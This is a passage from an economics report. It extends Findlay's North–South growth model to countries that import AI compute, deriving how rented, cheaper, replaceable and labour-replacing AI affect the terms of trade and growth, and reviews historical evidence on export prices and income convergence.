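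Faster copying doesn't always help the South. In the model of *Globalization of Production and the Technology Transfer Paradox* (2008), more copying and more production in the South lower its wage relative to the North's as long as the South makes only a few of the goods. In *Winners and Losers in a North-South Model of Growth, Innovation and Product Cycles* (Chui, Levine and Pearlman, 1999), the South passes through four stages, from making only a traditional good, to copying, to copying and inventing, to only inventing. While the South only copies, a faster flow of knowledge to it discourages invention in the North and slows world growth. Growth picks up once the South starts inventing. Even in the copying stage, both regions do better than they would without trade.

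The transfer rate t is probably much higher for open-weight AI models than for the chips that run them. Krugman's model has only one transfer rate, so it can't represent an importer that gets the AI models almost at once but has to keep buying the hardware.

### Northern owners of Southern machines

The coffee example had no foreign investment. Southern machines earn g_N/σ, or 10 per cent a year, while Northern ones might earn 5 per cent, so Northern owners would want to buy machines in the South. Their investment adds to the supply of coffee, and θ falls until a machine earns the same in both places. If that happens at 6 per cent, θ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, since a machine earns 0.2 containers a year.

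Southern owners still save 30 per cent of their profits, so their own stock of machines now grows by 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 per cent a year. The total number of machines in the South still has to grow by 3 per cent a year in the long run, because Northern demand for coffee grows at that rate. Northerners own the machines that make up the difference. After 48 years, Southern owners would hold little more than half their initial share of the machines, and eventually almost none. The South's output keeps up with the North's, but Southerners' income from capital falls behind.

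The modern sector may shrink as well. Local owners used to consume 70 per cent of their profits as coffee, whereas foreign owners sell all of theirs in the North. Northerners still spend 6 machines' worth on coffee for every 100 they earn. At a return of 6 per cent, that spending supports about 100 Southern machines, down from 200, and half as many jobs as before. This result comes from the example's very simple demand rule. Also, a South whose owners saved 60 per cent would earn a return of 5 per cent anyway and attract no Northern money.

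Burgstaller and Saavedra-Rivano put capital mobility into a North–South growth model in 1984. A later paper that cites them, *Capital internacional e mobilidade da mão de obra*, also finds that capital mobility can make the world economy contract, under what it calls a "reasonable assumption". In that model, letting workers move north has the opposite effect, expanding both the world's capital stock and modern employment in the South in proportion to the number of migrants the North admits.

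Foreign investors may also bring in a new industry. *Direct Foreign Investment, Globalization, and Northern Growth* (Dutt 1996) models Northern companies that invest in the South to make a good that competes directly with the Northern one. Opening the South to this investment raises the long-run equilibrium growth rate of both regions. But this equilibrium is probably a saddlepoint, so the world economy reaches it only from certain starting positions and otherwise drifts away from it, and the North could end up worse off. *Direct Foreign Investment, Transnational Corporations and Growth* (Dutt 1998) uses a similar model and finds that investment might make development more even, perhaps without the North sharing in the South's prosperity, but cannot rule out a widening gap.

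Dutt (1998), in *Direct Foreign Investment and North-South Trade*, recalls that Hans Singer argued in 1950 that investment from rich countries harms poor ones, and that many economists then agreed. By the 1990s few did, and the worry had become that Northern jobs were moving south. The models suggest that the effect on a country importing AI depends on who owns the data centres and what they produce. A foreign-owned centre that only serves local customers raises output at home but sends the profits abroad. One that lets the country sell something new is closer to Dutt's case.

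### One small country in a large South

The analysis so far treats the South as a single seller. Suppose instead that it is fifty countries of equal size, all growing the same coffee, and that owners in one of them start saving 40 per cent of their profits instead of 30. That country supplies only 2 per cent of the exports, so the price hardly moves, and its growth rises from 3 to 4 per cent. After 48 years, θ would have fallen by only about 1 per cent, to 0.495, and the country would still be growing by almost 4 per cent. Its economy would be more than 50 per cent larger than each of the others.

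If all fifty countries did the same, θ would fall to 0.375 and growth would return to 3 per cent in all of them. Findlay's result applies to the group as a whole, and a single country can grow faster than that for generations. The others would grow slightly more slowly as a result. If the thrifty country kept this up for centuries, it would come to make up most of the South, θ would approach 0.375, and the other forty-nine would grow by only 2.25 per cent.

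In Dutt's 1992 three-region model, the newly industrialised countries of East Asia sell one good and the rest of the South sells another. When the East Asian countries save more, they grow faster for a time and end up larger relative to the North, but their growth eventually returns to the Northern rate. They also spend less on Southern consumer goods and more on Northern machines, so the rest of the South ends up smaller. Dutt notes that Taiwan's saving rate rose from 20 to 32 per cent between 1965 and 1983, and South Korea's from 8 to 26 per cent. If the East Asian countries had instead grown mainly by taking customers from Northern firms, the rest of the South could have gained by selling to them. Dutt thought a loss more likely, because these countries bought little from the rest of the South.

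Income per head grew by 6.8 per cent a year in South Korea between 1965 and 1988, compared with 2.3 per cent in the rich countries and 0.2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. These figures fit the model, but Dutt himself warned against concluding from them that East Asia's growth held Africa back, because policies and much else changed in the same years.

Peter McGregor and Kim Swales used the small-country argument against Thirlwall's law. If competition forces everyone to sell identical goods at the same price, a small country can sell as much as it likes at that price, and foreign demand can't limit its growth. McCombie answered that exports should then hardly depend on world income, but estimates show that they do depend on it. He added that the measured response of exports to price is often weak. Much of this evidence comes from industrial countries, whose firms sell cars and machine tools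 under their own brands, so it is less relevant to coffee growers. Acemoglu and Ventura argue that fast-growing countries in general push down their own export prices.

Whether a country can escape depends on its share of the market for what it sells. Côte d'Ivoire has a small economy, but it grows more than a third of the world's cocoa, so it can't expand its harvest much without lowering the price. A country with a far larger economy that sells small amounts of many goods is less likely to lower prices by exporting more. A group of small AI importers could still lower the price if they all chose the same new export at once. McCombie was not convinced by the two statistical studies that claimed to find this effect.

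## AI compute as the imported capital good: what the equations give

In Findlay's model, the South buys a machine once, owns it, and can buy the same kind next year. Firms often rent AI instead, the AI they get for their money improves every year, and some firms could use something else. AI may also do work that only people could do before. The four extensions below, which are this report's own derivations, add these features to Findlay's equations one at a time. They keep the earlier numbers: g_N = 3 per cent, σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, which give θ* = 0.5 without AI. Where the result depends on demand, Northerners again spend 6 per cent of their income on coffee, enough to support 200 Southern machines for every 100 units of Northern output.

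### Rented AI

Suppose every Southern machine needs AI services to run, and the services cost b units of the Northern good a year. The owner pays this bill out of the machine's earnings and saves a share σ of what remains, so the South grows at the rate

g_S = σ(ρθ − b).

Setting this equal to g_N gives

θ* = (g_N/σ + b)/ρ.

With b = 0.02, θ* rises from 0.5 to (0.1 + 0.02)/0.2 = 0.6, and long-run growth is still 3 per cent. But the South's exports now have to pay for AI as well as machines. Each machine needs 0.02 units of AI a year plus 0.03 units of new machinery to keep up with the North, so the 6 units that Northerners spend on coffee support only 120 machines.

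| AI bill per machine (b) | θ* | Southern growth | Machines per 100 units of Northern output | Value of Southern output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 3% | 200 | 50 |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | 3% | 188 | 48 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 3% | 120 | 36 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | 3% | 86 | 30 |

If the seller of AI doubles its price, the South moves from the third row to the fourth. The mark-up reduces the South's relative size but not its long-run growth. Darity found that a mark-up on Northern goods in general leaves the long-run terms of trade unchanged, but a mark-up on AI alone raises θ* because AI becomes more expensive relative to machines. The higher θ* does not mean the South is better off, since it needs the extra income per container to pay the higher price of AI.

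The South's growth slumps at first. In the first year its 200 machines need 4 units of AI, which leaves 2 of the 6 units of export income for new machines, and growth drops from 3 to 1 per cent. Owners have to sell more coffee to pay for the AI, so θ falls to about 0.27 before climbing towards 0.6. After fourteen years growth is still only 1.75 per cent.

The second row of the table shows the effect of a cheaper supplier. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open-source models cost 90 per cent less than closed ones of the same intelligence. If the South could switch completely to open-source models, it would cut b from 0.02 to 0.002 and regain nearly all its lost size.

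The example so far assumes that AI adds nothing to the harvest and that firms need it only to keep their customers. At the old coffee price, an owner gains by renting AI if it raises a machine's earnings before the AI bill from 0.2 containers to more than 0.24. Suppose it raises them to 0.25. Once every owner has adopted it, θ* is 0.48 and growth is 3 per cent, but the South still has only 120 machines and two-fifths fewer jobs than it would have had without AI. Each owner was right to adopt, but export income didn't grow, and part of it now goes to the AI company. This result depends heavily on the demand rule. If cheaper coffee won many new customers, export income would rise and the South would lose less.

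### Cheaper AI

In this case the South buys its AI hardware outright, and the capacity Q that one unit of the Northern good buys grows at rate q. The South's capacity then grows at the rate σρθQ, which can be constant only if θ falls at rate q. Northerners spend a fixed share of their income on coffee, so the value of coffee exports grows at g_N whatever happens to the price. With θ falling at rate q, the volume of Southern output therefore grows at g_N + q.

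If q is 3 per cent, Southern output grows by 6 per cent a year. After 24 years the harvest is four times as large, but each container is worth half as much in Northern goods, so the value of the harvest has doubled. Northern output has also doubled, growing by 3 per cent a year, including any gains from better chips. The South therefore grows permanently faster than the North in volume but at the same rate in value. A container buys the same computing capacity every year, because the better chips make up for the cheaper coffee. Statisticians who adjust import prices for quality would report constant terms of trade for this country, and those who don't would report a steady fall.

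Felbermayr (2007), in *Specialization on a technologically stagnant sector need not be bad for growth*, obtained a related result for a South without unlimited labour. The South in his model makes only consumption goods, faces diminishing returns in production, and learns nothing from the North. Specialising still does not slow its growth, because investment goods keep getting cheaper and buying more of them stays worthwhile.

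The result changes if Northern spending on coffee depends on its price. If a 1 per cent fall in the price raises the volume sold by φ per cent, Southern output grows at g_N + φq in volume and at g_N + (φ − 1)q in value. With q = 3 per cent and φ = 2, the value of Southern output grows by 6 per cent a year. With φ = 0.5 it grows by only 1.5 per cent, and the South falls behind because the lower price brings too few extra sales to make up for the revenue lost on each unit. In the growth model of *Trade and Permanent Growth with Domestic and Foreign Capital Goods* (2026), too, technical progress lowers a country's export prices, and this raises its export revenue only if demand is price-elastic.

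In the extension, the modern sector also uses up the supply of workers faster. If each unit of capacity needs the same number of workers, the sector's employment grows by 6 per cent a year. If it starts with a fifth of the workforce, and the workforce grows by 1 per cent a year, it would employ everybody after about 33 years. Better chips may need fewer workers, though. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) simulates a fall in the price of imported AI in an economy like those of Latin America, where about half of all workers have informal jobs. When AI complemented formal workers, formal employment rose. When it replaced them, demand for formal workers weakened and more people moved into the informal sector, which plays much the same role as Lewis's subsistence sector.

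The price of AI has fallen roughly as this extension assumes. In the 2026 version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold. The average price users paid stayed fairly flat because they kept moving to better models, according to *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), a Stanford Digital Economy Lab abstract for a talk on the same research. These are prices for using models, however, and chip prices may have followed a different path.

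For a South that rents AI, a lower price shrinks the bill b only if use rises proportionally less than the price falls. Demirer and colleagues estimated a short-run price elasticity just above one, which would leave b about where it was. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, found that a 10 per cent lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use. On that estimate, b would shrink almost as fast as the price, and θ* would drift back towards 0.5. But the OpenRouter estimate compares different models, and the cheap ones do different work from the expensive ones, so it is weak evidence of what a firm would do if its own model became cheaper.

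### Replaceable AI

In Findlay's model all capital is imported. Suppose instead that a unit of capital combines imported parts, such as chips, with home-made ones, such as buildings, power supply and simpler equipment. A home-made part costs one container of coffee and an imported part costs 1/θ containers. The weight of the imported part is 0.2, meaning that firms spend a fifth of their investment budget on imports when the two kinds of part cost the same. The elasticity of substitution, η, measures how readily firms switch when they don't. The cost of a unit of capital in containers is then

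P = [0.2 × (1/θ)^(1−η) + 0.8]^(1/(1−η)),

and the South grows at σρ/P. With η = 2 this simplifies to

g_S = 0.06 × (0.8 + 0.2θ).

Even if coffee became almost worthless abroad, the South would grow by 4.8 per cent a year using only home-made parts. This is above the North's 3 per cent, so no price of coffee can make the two growth rates converge. The South's terms of trade keep falling, eventually by about 0.9 per cent a year, but it outgrows the North in value too, by close to a percentage point a year.

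The next table gives Southern growth at different coffee prices, with Findlay's own case in the first row.

| Elasticity of substitution (η) | Growth at θ = 1 | At θ = 0.5 | At θ = 0.1 | As θ nears zero | θ* for 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All capital imported | 6% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 6% | 5.2% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.03 |
| 1.4 | 6% | 5.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% | none |
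| 2 | 6% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 4.8% | none |

An input is essential if output falls towards zero without it, which here requires an elasticity of 1 or less. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe production with an elasticity below 1 as a chain of "weak links", in which even an infinite amount of one input yields only finite output. If imported AI is essential, the tie holds. The tie can also hold when imported AI is not essential. With an elasticity of 1.2, the South could do without imports but would then grow by only 2 per cent, so the price of coffee would still settle at a level that gives 3 per cent growth. With these numbers, the tie breaks only when the elasticity is above about 1.3.

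In broad trade data, countries fall on both sides of that line. Devarajan, Go and Robinson (2023), in *Trade Elasticities in Aggregate Models*, estimated how readily 191 countries substitute between imports and domestic goods. The elasticity averaged about 0.7 in developing countries and 1.4 in high-income ones. The paper also cites a study of tariff changes in which the elasticity was 0.76 after one year and between 1.75 and 2.25 after seven to ten. So a country that looks trapped a year after a price rise may have found substitutes a decade later. These figures cover goods in general, and an advanced chip is probably harder to replace than a shirt or a tractor.

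Evidence on AI itself is thinner. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily researchers' work can replace compute in AI research. The estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58 when the equation uses total research compute. When it uses the number of experiments at the scale of frontier models, the estimate is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically no different from zero. So compute is either easy to replace or essential, depending on the specification. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise leaves open whether compute for experiments, training or running models would hold research back. Importing firms mostly use AI and don't develop it, so neither result settles how easily they can replace compute.

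An essential imported input can tie a poorer country's growth to a richer country's so gradually that the effect is hard to notice. With an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, the poorer country's growth would take about 120 years to fall from 5.2 to 3.8 per cent. Lee's *Capital Goods Imports and Long-Run Growth* (1994) uses this elasticity in a model without Lewis's surplus labour. In that model, the poorer country grows faster while it catches up, and faster still if it uses more of the cheap imported equipment, but it ends at the richer country's growth rate. Lee doubted that imported and domestic capital could fully replace each other, since a country can't run imported locomotives without railways of its own.

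For a rich importer, the lack of surplus labour matters more than the elasticity. *Trade and Permanent Growth with Domestic and Foreign Capital Goods* was partly prompted by Germany, a strong exporter of machinery that now depends on imported batteries, advanced chips and digital machines. In that model, too, imported capital is essential and the elasticity is 1, but the number of workers is limited. One example is a country with a constant population whose own technical progress would raise income per head by 1 per cent a year. Imported capital earns 10 per cent of its income and domestic capital 20 per cent, the price elasticity of its exports is 2 and their income elasticity is 1. If the world economy grows by 3 per cent, the model's formula gives 1.13 per cent growth per head, and an extra percentage point of world growth would add only 0.07 of a point. The country's growth therefore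 comes almost entirely from its own technical progress, although it depends on foreign machines as completely as Findlay's South does.

### Automated labour

The three extensions so far leave the North growing at 3 per cent. In the earlier Solow example, a country that saved 18 per cent of its output ran short of workers for its machines, and its growth settled at 18/6 = 3 per cent once its capital was worth six years of output. If AI could do the missing workers' jobs, diminishing returns would not set in. If capital stayed at, say, three years of output, the North would grow by 18/3 = 6 per cent a year for as long as it kept saving at that rate, and g_N would depend on saving instead of the labour force.

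The South benefits as it did when g_N doubled in the coffee example. Richer Northerners bid θ up to 1, and Southern growth eventually reaches 6 per cent too. The South needs no AI of its own for this, but it has to sell something that the North still wants and cannot make more cheaply. The process may take a long time. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

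AI could replace Southern workers too. In the coffee example, a machine produces 0.5 containers a year and its crew costs 0.3. If AI ran the machine for b = 0.1, θ* would be (0.1 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4, and the AI would cost 0.25 containers, less than the crew. Owners would switch to AI, and the modern sector would employ nobody. Growth would still be 3 per cent if the North grew at its old rate, so Southern growth would remain tied to Northern growth. But the wages that had gone to Southern workers would go mostly to the AI seller and, through cheaper coffee, to Northern consumers.

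The South's growth does not catch up with the North's if AI can also make what the South sells. Suppose a country exports call-centre work instead of coffee, and Northern firms can get the same work from AI for 0.4 units of their own good. No one will pay the South more than that, so θ cannot rise above 0.4. With θ at 0.4, the South grows by 0.06 × 0.4 = 2.4 per cent a year while the North grows by 6 per cent. After thirty years, the North's output is nearly six times its starting level and the South's is only about twice. *Does international trade lead to uneven development or convergent growth?* (Sasaki, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without AI.

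This ceiling would fall as AI got cheaper. If the cost of automated call-centre work dropped by 10 per cent a year, Southern growth would be down to 0.8 per cent after ten years. If the South also had to rent AI at b = 0.02, it would stop growing after about 13 years, when θ reached 0.1 and a machine's earnings only just covered the cost of renting its AI. AI could therefore end growth in a country that sells customer service while speeding it up in one that sells cocoa.

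### The facts that would decide the matter

Which of these cases applies to a given importer depends on four things that can be measured, at least in principle.

- Whether AI is essential there. The relevant comparison is with whatever the country would use instead, which might be an open-weight model on older chips or an office full of clerks. Trade averages can't show this, but a supply cut-off could, if output fell and stayed down for years after firms had had time to adapt.
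- AI's share of investment. With an elasticity of 2, the tie to 3 per cent breaks only if the weight of imports is below one half. *Estimating Capital-Use Matrices and Imported Needs* (2024) found that in six Latin American and Caribbean countries more than 45 per cent of each invested dollar goes to foreign producers, directly or indirectly. A weight of 0.45 would put the floor under growth at 3.3 per cent, barely above the North's rate. But that figure covers imports of every kind. If AI is the only import that is hard to replace, its own share matters, and it is much smaller.
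- The price path of AI, for chips and for model access separately. What counts for an importer that rents is its total bill, so the price has to be set against how much more its firms use as AI gets cheaper.
- Demand for the country's exports. Three numbers matter here: how much more the North buys when it gets richer, how much more it buys when the price falls, and what it would cost the North to have AI do the same work.

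## Historical statistics on growth and terms of trade

Countries have bought machinery from a few industrial leaders for about 150 years, so there is a long record for checking whether the buyers' growth is tied to the leaders' growth. Growth rates show whether the buyers kept pace. But the two groups could grow at the same rate for unrelated reasons, so a test of Findlay's explanation must also check whether a buyer's export prices fell when it grew faster.

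### Lewis's engine of growth

Findlay's model uses Lewis's theory of surplus labour for the South. A year before the model appeared, Lewis compared world trade in primary products, such as crops and minerals, with industrial production in the rich countries in his Nobel lecture, *The Slowing Down of the Engine of Growth* (1979). Between 1873 and 1913, this trade grew 0.87 times as fast as industrial production. The ratio was about the same in the two decades to 1973, although both grew much faster. If industrial production in the rich countries grew by 5 per cent a year, poorer countries could therefore expect to sell about 4.4 per cent more each year.

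Lewis estimated that total output grew about 5 per cent a year in both rich and poorer countries in the quarter-century to 1973. Population grew faster in the poorer countries, so their output per head rose by only 2.5 per cent a year, against 4 per cent in the rich ones. At those rates, a country that began with a tenth of the rich countries' output per head would have had about 7 per cent after 25 years.

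The equal growth of total output fits Findlay's result, but the rest of the record fits less well. In Findlay's model a Southern worker produces no more at the end than at the beginning, whereas output per head in these countries nearly doubled. Lewis expected faster growth in the rich countries to improve the poorer countries' terms of trade, and noted that this time it hadn't. Under Findlay's formula, θ* = g_N/(σρ), that could happen only if Southern saving or productivity rose enough to cancel the effect. They may have, since saving rose steeply in South Korea and Taiwan. Lewis thought that growth in the rich countries affected the poorer ones through the volume of goods the rich countries bought, and that prices had little to do with it.

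The figures are also rough, because those for world trade in primary products include the exports of rich farming countries, and Lewis said he couldn't vouch for the accuracy of the growth statistics.

Lewis then asked what poorer countries could do if the rich ones slowed down. Suppose poorer countries need their exports to grow by 6 per cent a year, but the rich countries, which take 70 per cent of those exports, will buy only 4 per cent more each year. Sales to everyone else then have to grow by about 11 per cent a year at first (0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 11 ≈ 6). One poor country could sell more to the rich countries only by taking sales from another, so he proposed that poorer countries trade much more with each other.

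To do this, the countries of the South would have to make what they were importing. Lewis thought that as a group they could soon supply their own food, fertiliser, cement and steel. Machinery would take longer because of economies of scale, constant improvements in technology, and patented or secret knowledge, which are also obstacles to making AI chips. But machinery already made up at least 15 per cent of manufacturing output in eight of these countries, including India, Brazil and South Korea. Lewis was in effect proposing that the South as a whole give up complete specialisation, while its smaller members went on importing machines from the larger ones. He expected exporters of raw materials to suffer, since he did not assume that the new industrial countries would consume more commodities such as coffee.

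### Export prices of countries that grow faster

Findlay's price mechanism can work without a North and a South. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, modelled a world of many countries, each making its own set of goods and buying everyone else's. Capital has no diminishing returns in production, so without trade a country that saved more would grow faster forever. With trade, such a country sells ever more of the same goods, so their prices fall, the return on its capital falls, and its growth slows to the world rate.

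This gives a growth tie without surplus labour and without one-way dependence. Each country needs the others' goods, and the saving and technology of all of them together determine the world's growth rate. The model also gives a formula that economists can take to the data. Writing φ, as before, for the price elasticity of demand for a country's exports, and g_W for the growth of the world economy,

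change in terms of trade = −(g − g_W)/(φ − 1) + a technology term.

The technology term covers anything that raises demand for a country's goods, such as new products. If φ is 2.6 and a country outgrows the world by one percentage point a year through saving alone, its terms of trade fall by about 0.6 percent a year. If it grows by learning to make new products, its terms of trade need not fall.

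A simple comparison of growth and the terms of trade across 79 countries between 1965 and 1985 showed no relation, but it mixed the two kinds of growth. Acemoglu and Ventura therefore tried to isolate growth that came from accumulating capital. They relied on other economists' finding that a country poorer than its schooling and life expectancy would suggest tends to catch up by accumulating capital.

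They first predicted each country's growth from its income in 1965, allowing for schooling, life expectancy and membership of the oil cartel OPEC. A country with half the income of an otherwise similar one grew about 1.3 percentage points a year faster. They then compared predicted, not actual, growth with the change in the terms of trade. Each extra percentage point of growth went with a fall of 0.6 percentage points a year in the terms of trade. Over the twenty years, the poorer country's terms of trade would have fallen by about 15 per cent relative to the richer one's. The often-quoted figure of 0.7 comes from the working-paper version.

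The standard error is 0.27, so the true effect could be close to zero or above one. When Acemoglu and Ventura left out the OPEC countries, the estimate hardly changed but was no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. They asked readers to treat the result with caution.

The method assumes that a country's income in 1965 affected its terms of trade only through its later growth. This assumption could fail in two ways. Poor countries may have been copying technology as well as accumulating capital, which would hide part of the fall in prices, so Acemoglu and Ventura regarded 0.6 as a lower bound. Poor countries also exported more farm goods, whose prices might have fallen for other reasons, which would exaggerate the effect. In *Uneven Growth in the Extensive Margin*, Ourens (2018) extended the sample to 2005 for the 55 countries with data and got 0.69. When he allowed separately for countries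 that export mainly farm goods, the estimate stayed between 0.6 and 0.7.

An effect of 0.6 is weaker than in the coffee example, where the price falls by a full point for each extra point of growth in volume. If exports grow in step with output, a country that grows one point faster can still increase its imports 0.4 points faster. Countries also move slowly towards the common growth rate. With exports at 30 per cent of output, Acemoglu and Ventura calculate that a country closes about 1.1 per cent of the gap to its long-run position each year, so closing half of it takes about 63 years.

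The terms of trade can't be the only force that keeps countries' incomes from diverging, because with the same numbers the model makes income too sensitive to saving. A country that saves 22 per cent of its income instead of 20 ends up about two-thirds richer relative to the others. Real income differences are smaller than this implies, and Acemoglu and Ventura suggest that diminishing returns or the spread of technology also limits divergence.

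### East Asia and the farm exporters

Acemoglu and Ventura give South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and the Philippines as examples of countries that should have grown fast because they started out poor, and whose terms of trade worsened compared with those of Mexico, Switzerland or France. In South Korea and Taiwan, at least, the falling prices did not stop growth. The earlier example of fifty coffee growers would suggest this result, since each of these countries sold only a small share of the world's exports.

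Japan grew quickly between 1955 and 1965 without any fall in its terms of trade. Krugman (1989) attributed this to changes in the goods Japan exported. Demand for each product may have been limited, but Japan kept adding new ones, so total demand for its exports grew along with its manufacturing capacity.

Ourens found that most countries still selling mainly farm goods in 2000 had grown slowly compared with the United States since 1965, and that their terms of trade had fallen. Under Acemoglu and Ventura's mechanism, slow growth should have raised their export prices. Ourens's explanation is that farming produces fewer new goods than manufacturing, while buyers like variety and move their spending towards the sector that offers more of it. Over ten-year periods from 1962 on, the number of different manufactured products a country exported rose by 38 per cent on average, and the number of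 farm products by 16 per cent.

The evidence suggests that an AI importer's export prices will fall if it uses AI to produce more of what it already sells. It has a chance of growing as Japan did by using AI to develop goods and services it couldn't sell before.

The East Asian record also bears on how a country pays for its machines. Unlike Findlay's South, a real country can borrow, and economists would expect foreign money to go where growth is fastest. Gourinchas and Jeanne (2007), in *Capital Flows to Developing Countries*, found nearly the reverse among 69 developing countries between 1980 and 2000:

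| 1980–2000 | South Korea | Madagascar |
|---|---|---|
| Investment, share of output | 32% | 2.8% |
| Net capital inflow, share of output | almost none | 6% |
| Growth of output per worker, per year | 5.4% | −1.3% |
| Growth of productivity, per year | 4.5% | −1.1% |

Output per South Korean worker grew 5.4 per cent a year, nearly tripling in twenty years, and the country financed almost all of the investment itself. Findlay's assumption that the South cannot borrow is therefore less unrealistic than it seems, at least for the countries that grew fastest.

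South Korea isn't a clean test of the tie between Southern and Northern growth, because it stopped being the kind of country Findlay described. It was one of the eight machinery makers on Lewis's list in 1979, and by the late 1980s it was exporting machinery on a large scale. Supporters of the model can argue that South Korea grew faster than the North because it left the South, while critics can argue that a model in which no country ever leaves misses the most important thing that happened. Both are right about South Korea, and their disagreement matters for AI because it depends on how many countries can move from buying the equipment to making it.

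### Catch-up since 2000

In a World Bank comparison of twenty-year periods, richer countries grew faster on average than poorer ones in 1960–79 and 1980–99, but more slowly in 2000–2019. Kremer, Willis and You (2021), in *Converging to Convergence*, found that a country with half the income per head of another grew about a third of a percentage point a year more slowly between 1985 and 1995, but about half a point faster between 2005 and 2015.

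Developing countries have been slow to catch up with rich ones. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021), in *The New Era of Unconditional Convergence*, estimated from 124 countries that at the pace of 2000–2019 the average developing country would need about 170 years to close half the gap to its long-run income. Middle-income countries have grown faster than either the poorest or the richest. India has done much better than the average. Adjusted for price differences, income per head in the United States was 17 times India's in 1950, nearly 30 times in 1990 and 9 times in 2017.

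Economists disagree on how much of the narrowing gap between rich and poor countries comes from poorer countries growing faster. Patel and colleagues found that after the mid-1990s, average growth fell by about half a percentage point in rich countries and rose by a little under one point in low-income countries and 1.5 points in middle-income ones. Kremer and colleagues also found both changes and gave them equal weight. *Convergence from Above* (Imam, 2026) emphasizes the slowdown in rich countries. It estimates a long-run path for each country and finds that countries above their path later grew more slowly and tended to fall in the world ranking, sometimes after a banking crisis.

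Findlay's model ties Southern growth to Northern growth, so the South should have slowed when the North did. Instead, Southern growth rose for about twenty years. A small South can outgrow the North for a long time in the model, but its growth should still slow along the way. So either the tie is weak or something stronger offset it.

After about 2000, China bought far more raw materials, and Ourens found that the terms of trade of farm exporters improved with its arrival in world markets. Once he included the years up to 2010, he could no longer find a clear fall in the terms of trade even for heavily agricultural countries. Lewis had thought that a few large poorer countries might grow on their own account, import heavily and partly replace the rich countries as customers, forming "a new centre". If China counts as part of the North from 2000 onwards, the North's growth slowed less, and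 the link between Northern and Southern growth looks stronger. However, a theory is hard to disprove if we can choose the North's members after seeing who grew. For AI, China's place among the leaders is easier to justify beforehand, because it makes its own chips and models.

The catch-up may not last. Kremer and colleagues acknowledged that it could be a blip, though they still found it when they excluded resource-rich countries. According to the World Bank (2026), about one in four developing economies were poorer per head at the end of 2025 than in 2019. Six months later, the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) described nearly a lost decade of convergence for developing economies other than China and India, after shocks that included an energy crisis. Citing that forecast, Fortune (2026) reported that almost half of all developing economies had not narrowed their income gap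 with rich countries since 2019. The Global Development Institute at the University of Manchester found that inequality among Global South countries stopped falling around 2015.

Growth in total output differs from growth in output per head, as it did in Lewis's day. The World Bank forecasts total growth in 2025 of 4.1 per cent for sub-Saharan Africa and 1.8 per cent for the advanced economies. Their populations grow by roughly 2.5 and 0.3 per cent a year respectively, so output per head grows by about 1.6 and 1.5 per cent. Findlay's model ties the South's growth in total output to the North's. By that measure sub-Saharan Africa is growing faster than the North, but its output per head is barely catching up.

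A study by Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan, as reported in AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*, found much larger numbers, with the gap growing by 170 to 270 per cent since 1960. A gap measured in dollars would grow that much in sixty years if incomes in both regions rose by 1.7 to 2.2 per cent a year and the ratio between them stayed the same. Such an increase therefore does not show that the growth tie failed.

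### Imported machines and unstable prices

The statistics so far compare rich and poor countries, but Findlay's argument is about countries that import their machines. Lee, whose model of imported equipment appeared earlier, also compared countries over 1960–85 and found that those using more imported equipment relative to home-made equipment grew faster, especially among developing countries. This supports the idea that imported machines are useful, but it does not show that growth depends on them, because a country that is growing for other reasons and investing in modern factories will also buy more foreign equipment.

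A second kind of study examines the export earnings that pay for imported machines. Parantap Basu and Darryl McLeod (1992) studied twelve developing countries, mostly in Latin America. *Winners and losers in the commodity lottery* (Blattman, Hwang and Williamson, 2007) summarises their finding that better export prices let these countries buy more imported equipment and intermediate goods, which raised output. This is the first half of Findlay's mechanism, the step from θ to g_S. Acemoglu and Ventura's estimate covers the other half, from faster growth back to lower export prices.

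Blattman and colleagues tested the first half on a much longer record, from 1870 to 1939. They collected data for 35 countries, 29 of which formed a "Periphery" that sold mainly primary products, including Brazil, India, Canada and Denmark. For each country they fitted a smooth trend to the terms of trade and measured how far yearly values differed from it. They then compared decades within the same country, which removes the influence of anything constant, such as climate.

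The trend in the terms of trade made almost no difference to growth in the Periphery, but volatility reduced it. A country whose terms of trade were one standard deviation more volatile grew about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly, at a time when average growth per head was only about 1 per cent. The result held when countries large enough to influence world prices were excluded. Canada outgrew Indonesia by about 1 percentage point a year, and its steadier export prices would account for 0.3 points of that.

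Lower investment seems to be one reason. The same difference in volatility was associated with 33 to 58 per cent less capital from Britain, then the world's main foreign investor. Blattman and colleagues warn that this result is less robust than the one for growth. British capital was also small relative to most countries' output, so volatility probably slowed growth in other ways too.

Findlay's model predicts only a small effect of the terms-of-trade trend on growth, so the lack of a detectable effect does not contradict it. If the terms of trade fall by 1 per cent a year for ten years, they are on average about 5 per cent lower over the decade than they would otherwise have been. Southern growth of 3 per cent would then average about 2.85 per cent, a loss of 0.15 percentage points. Blattman and colleagues estimated a loss of 0.05 points with a standard error of 0.12, which is too imprecise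 to distinguish Findlay's prediction from no effect.

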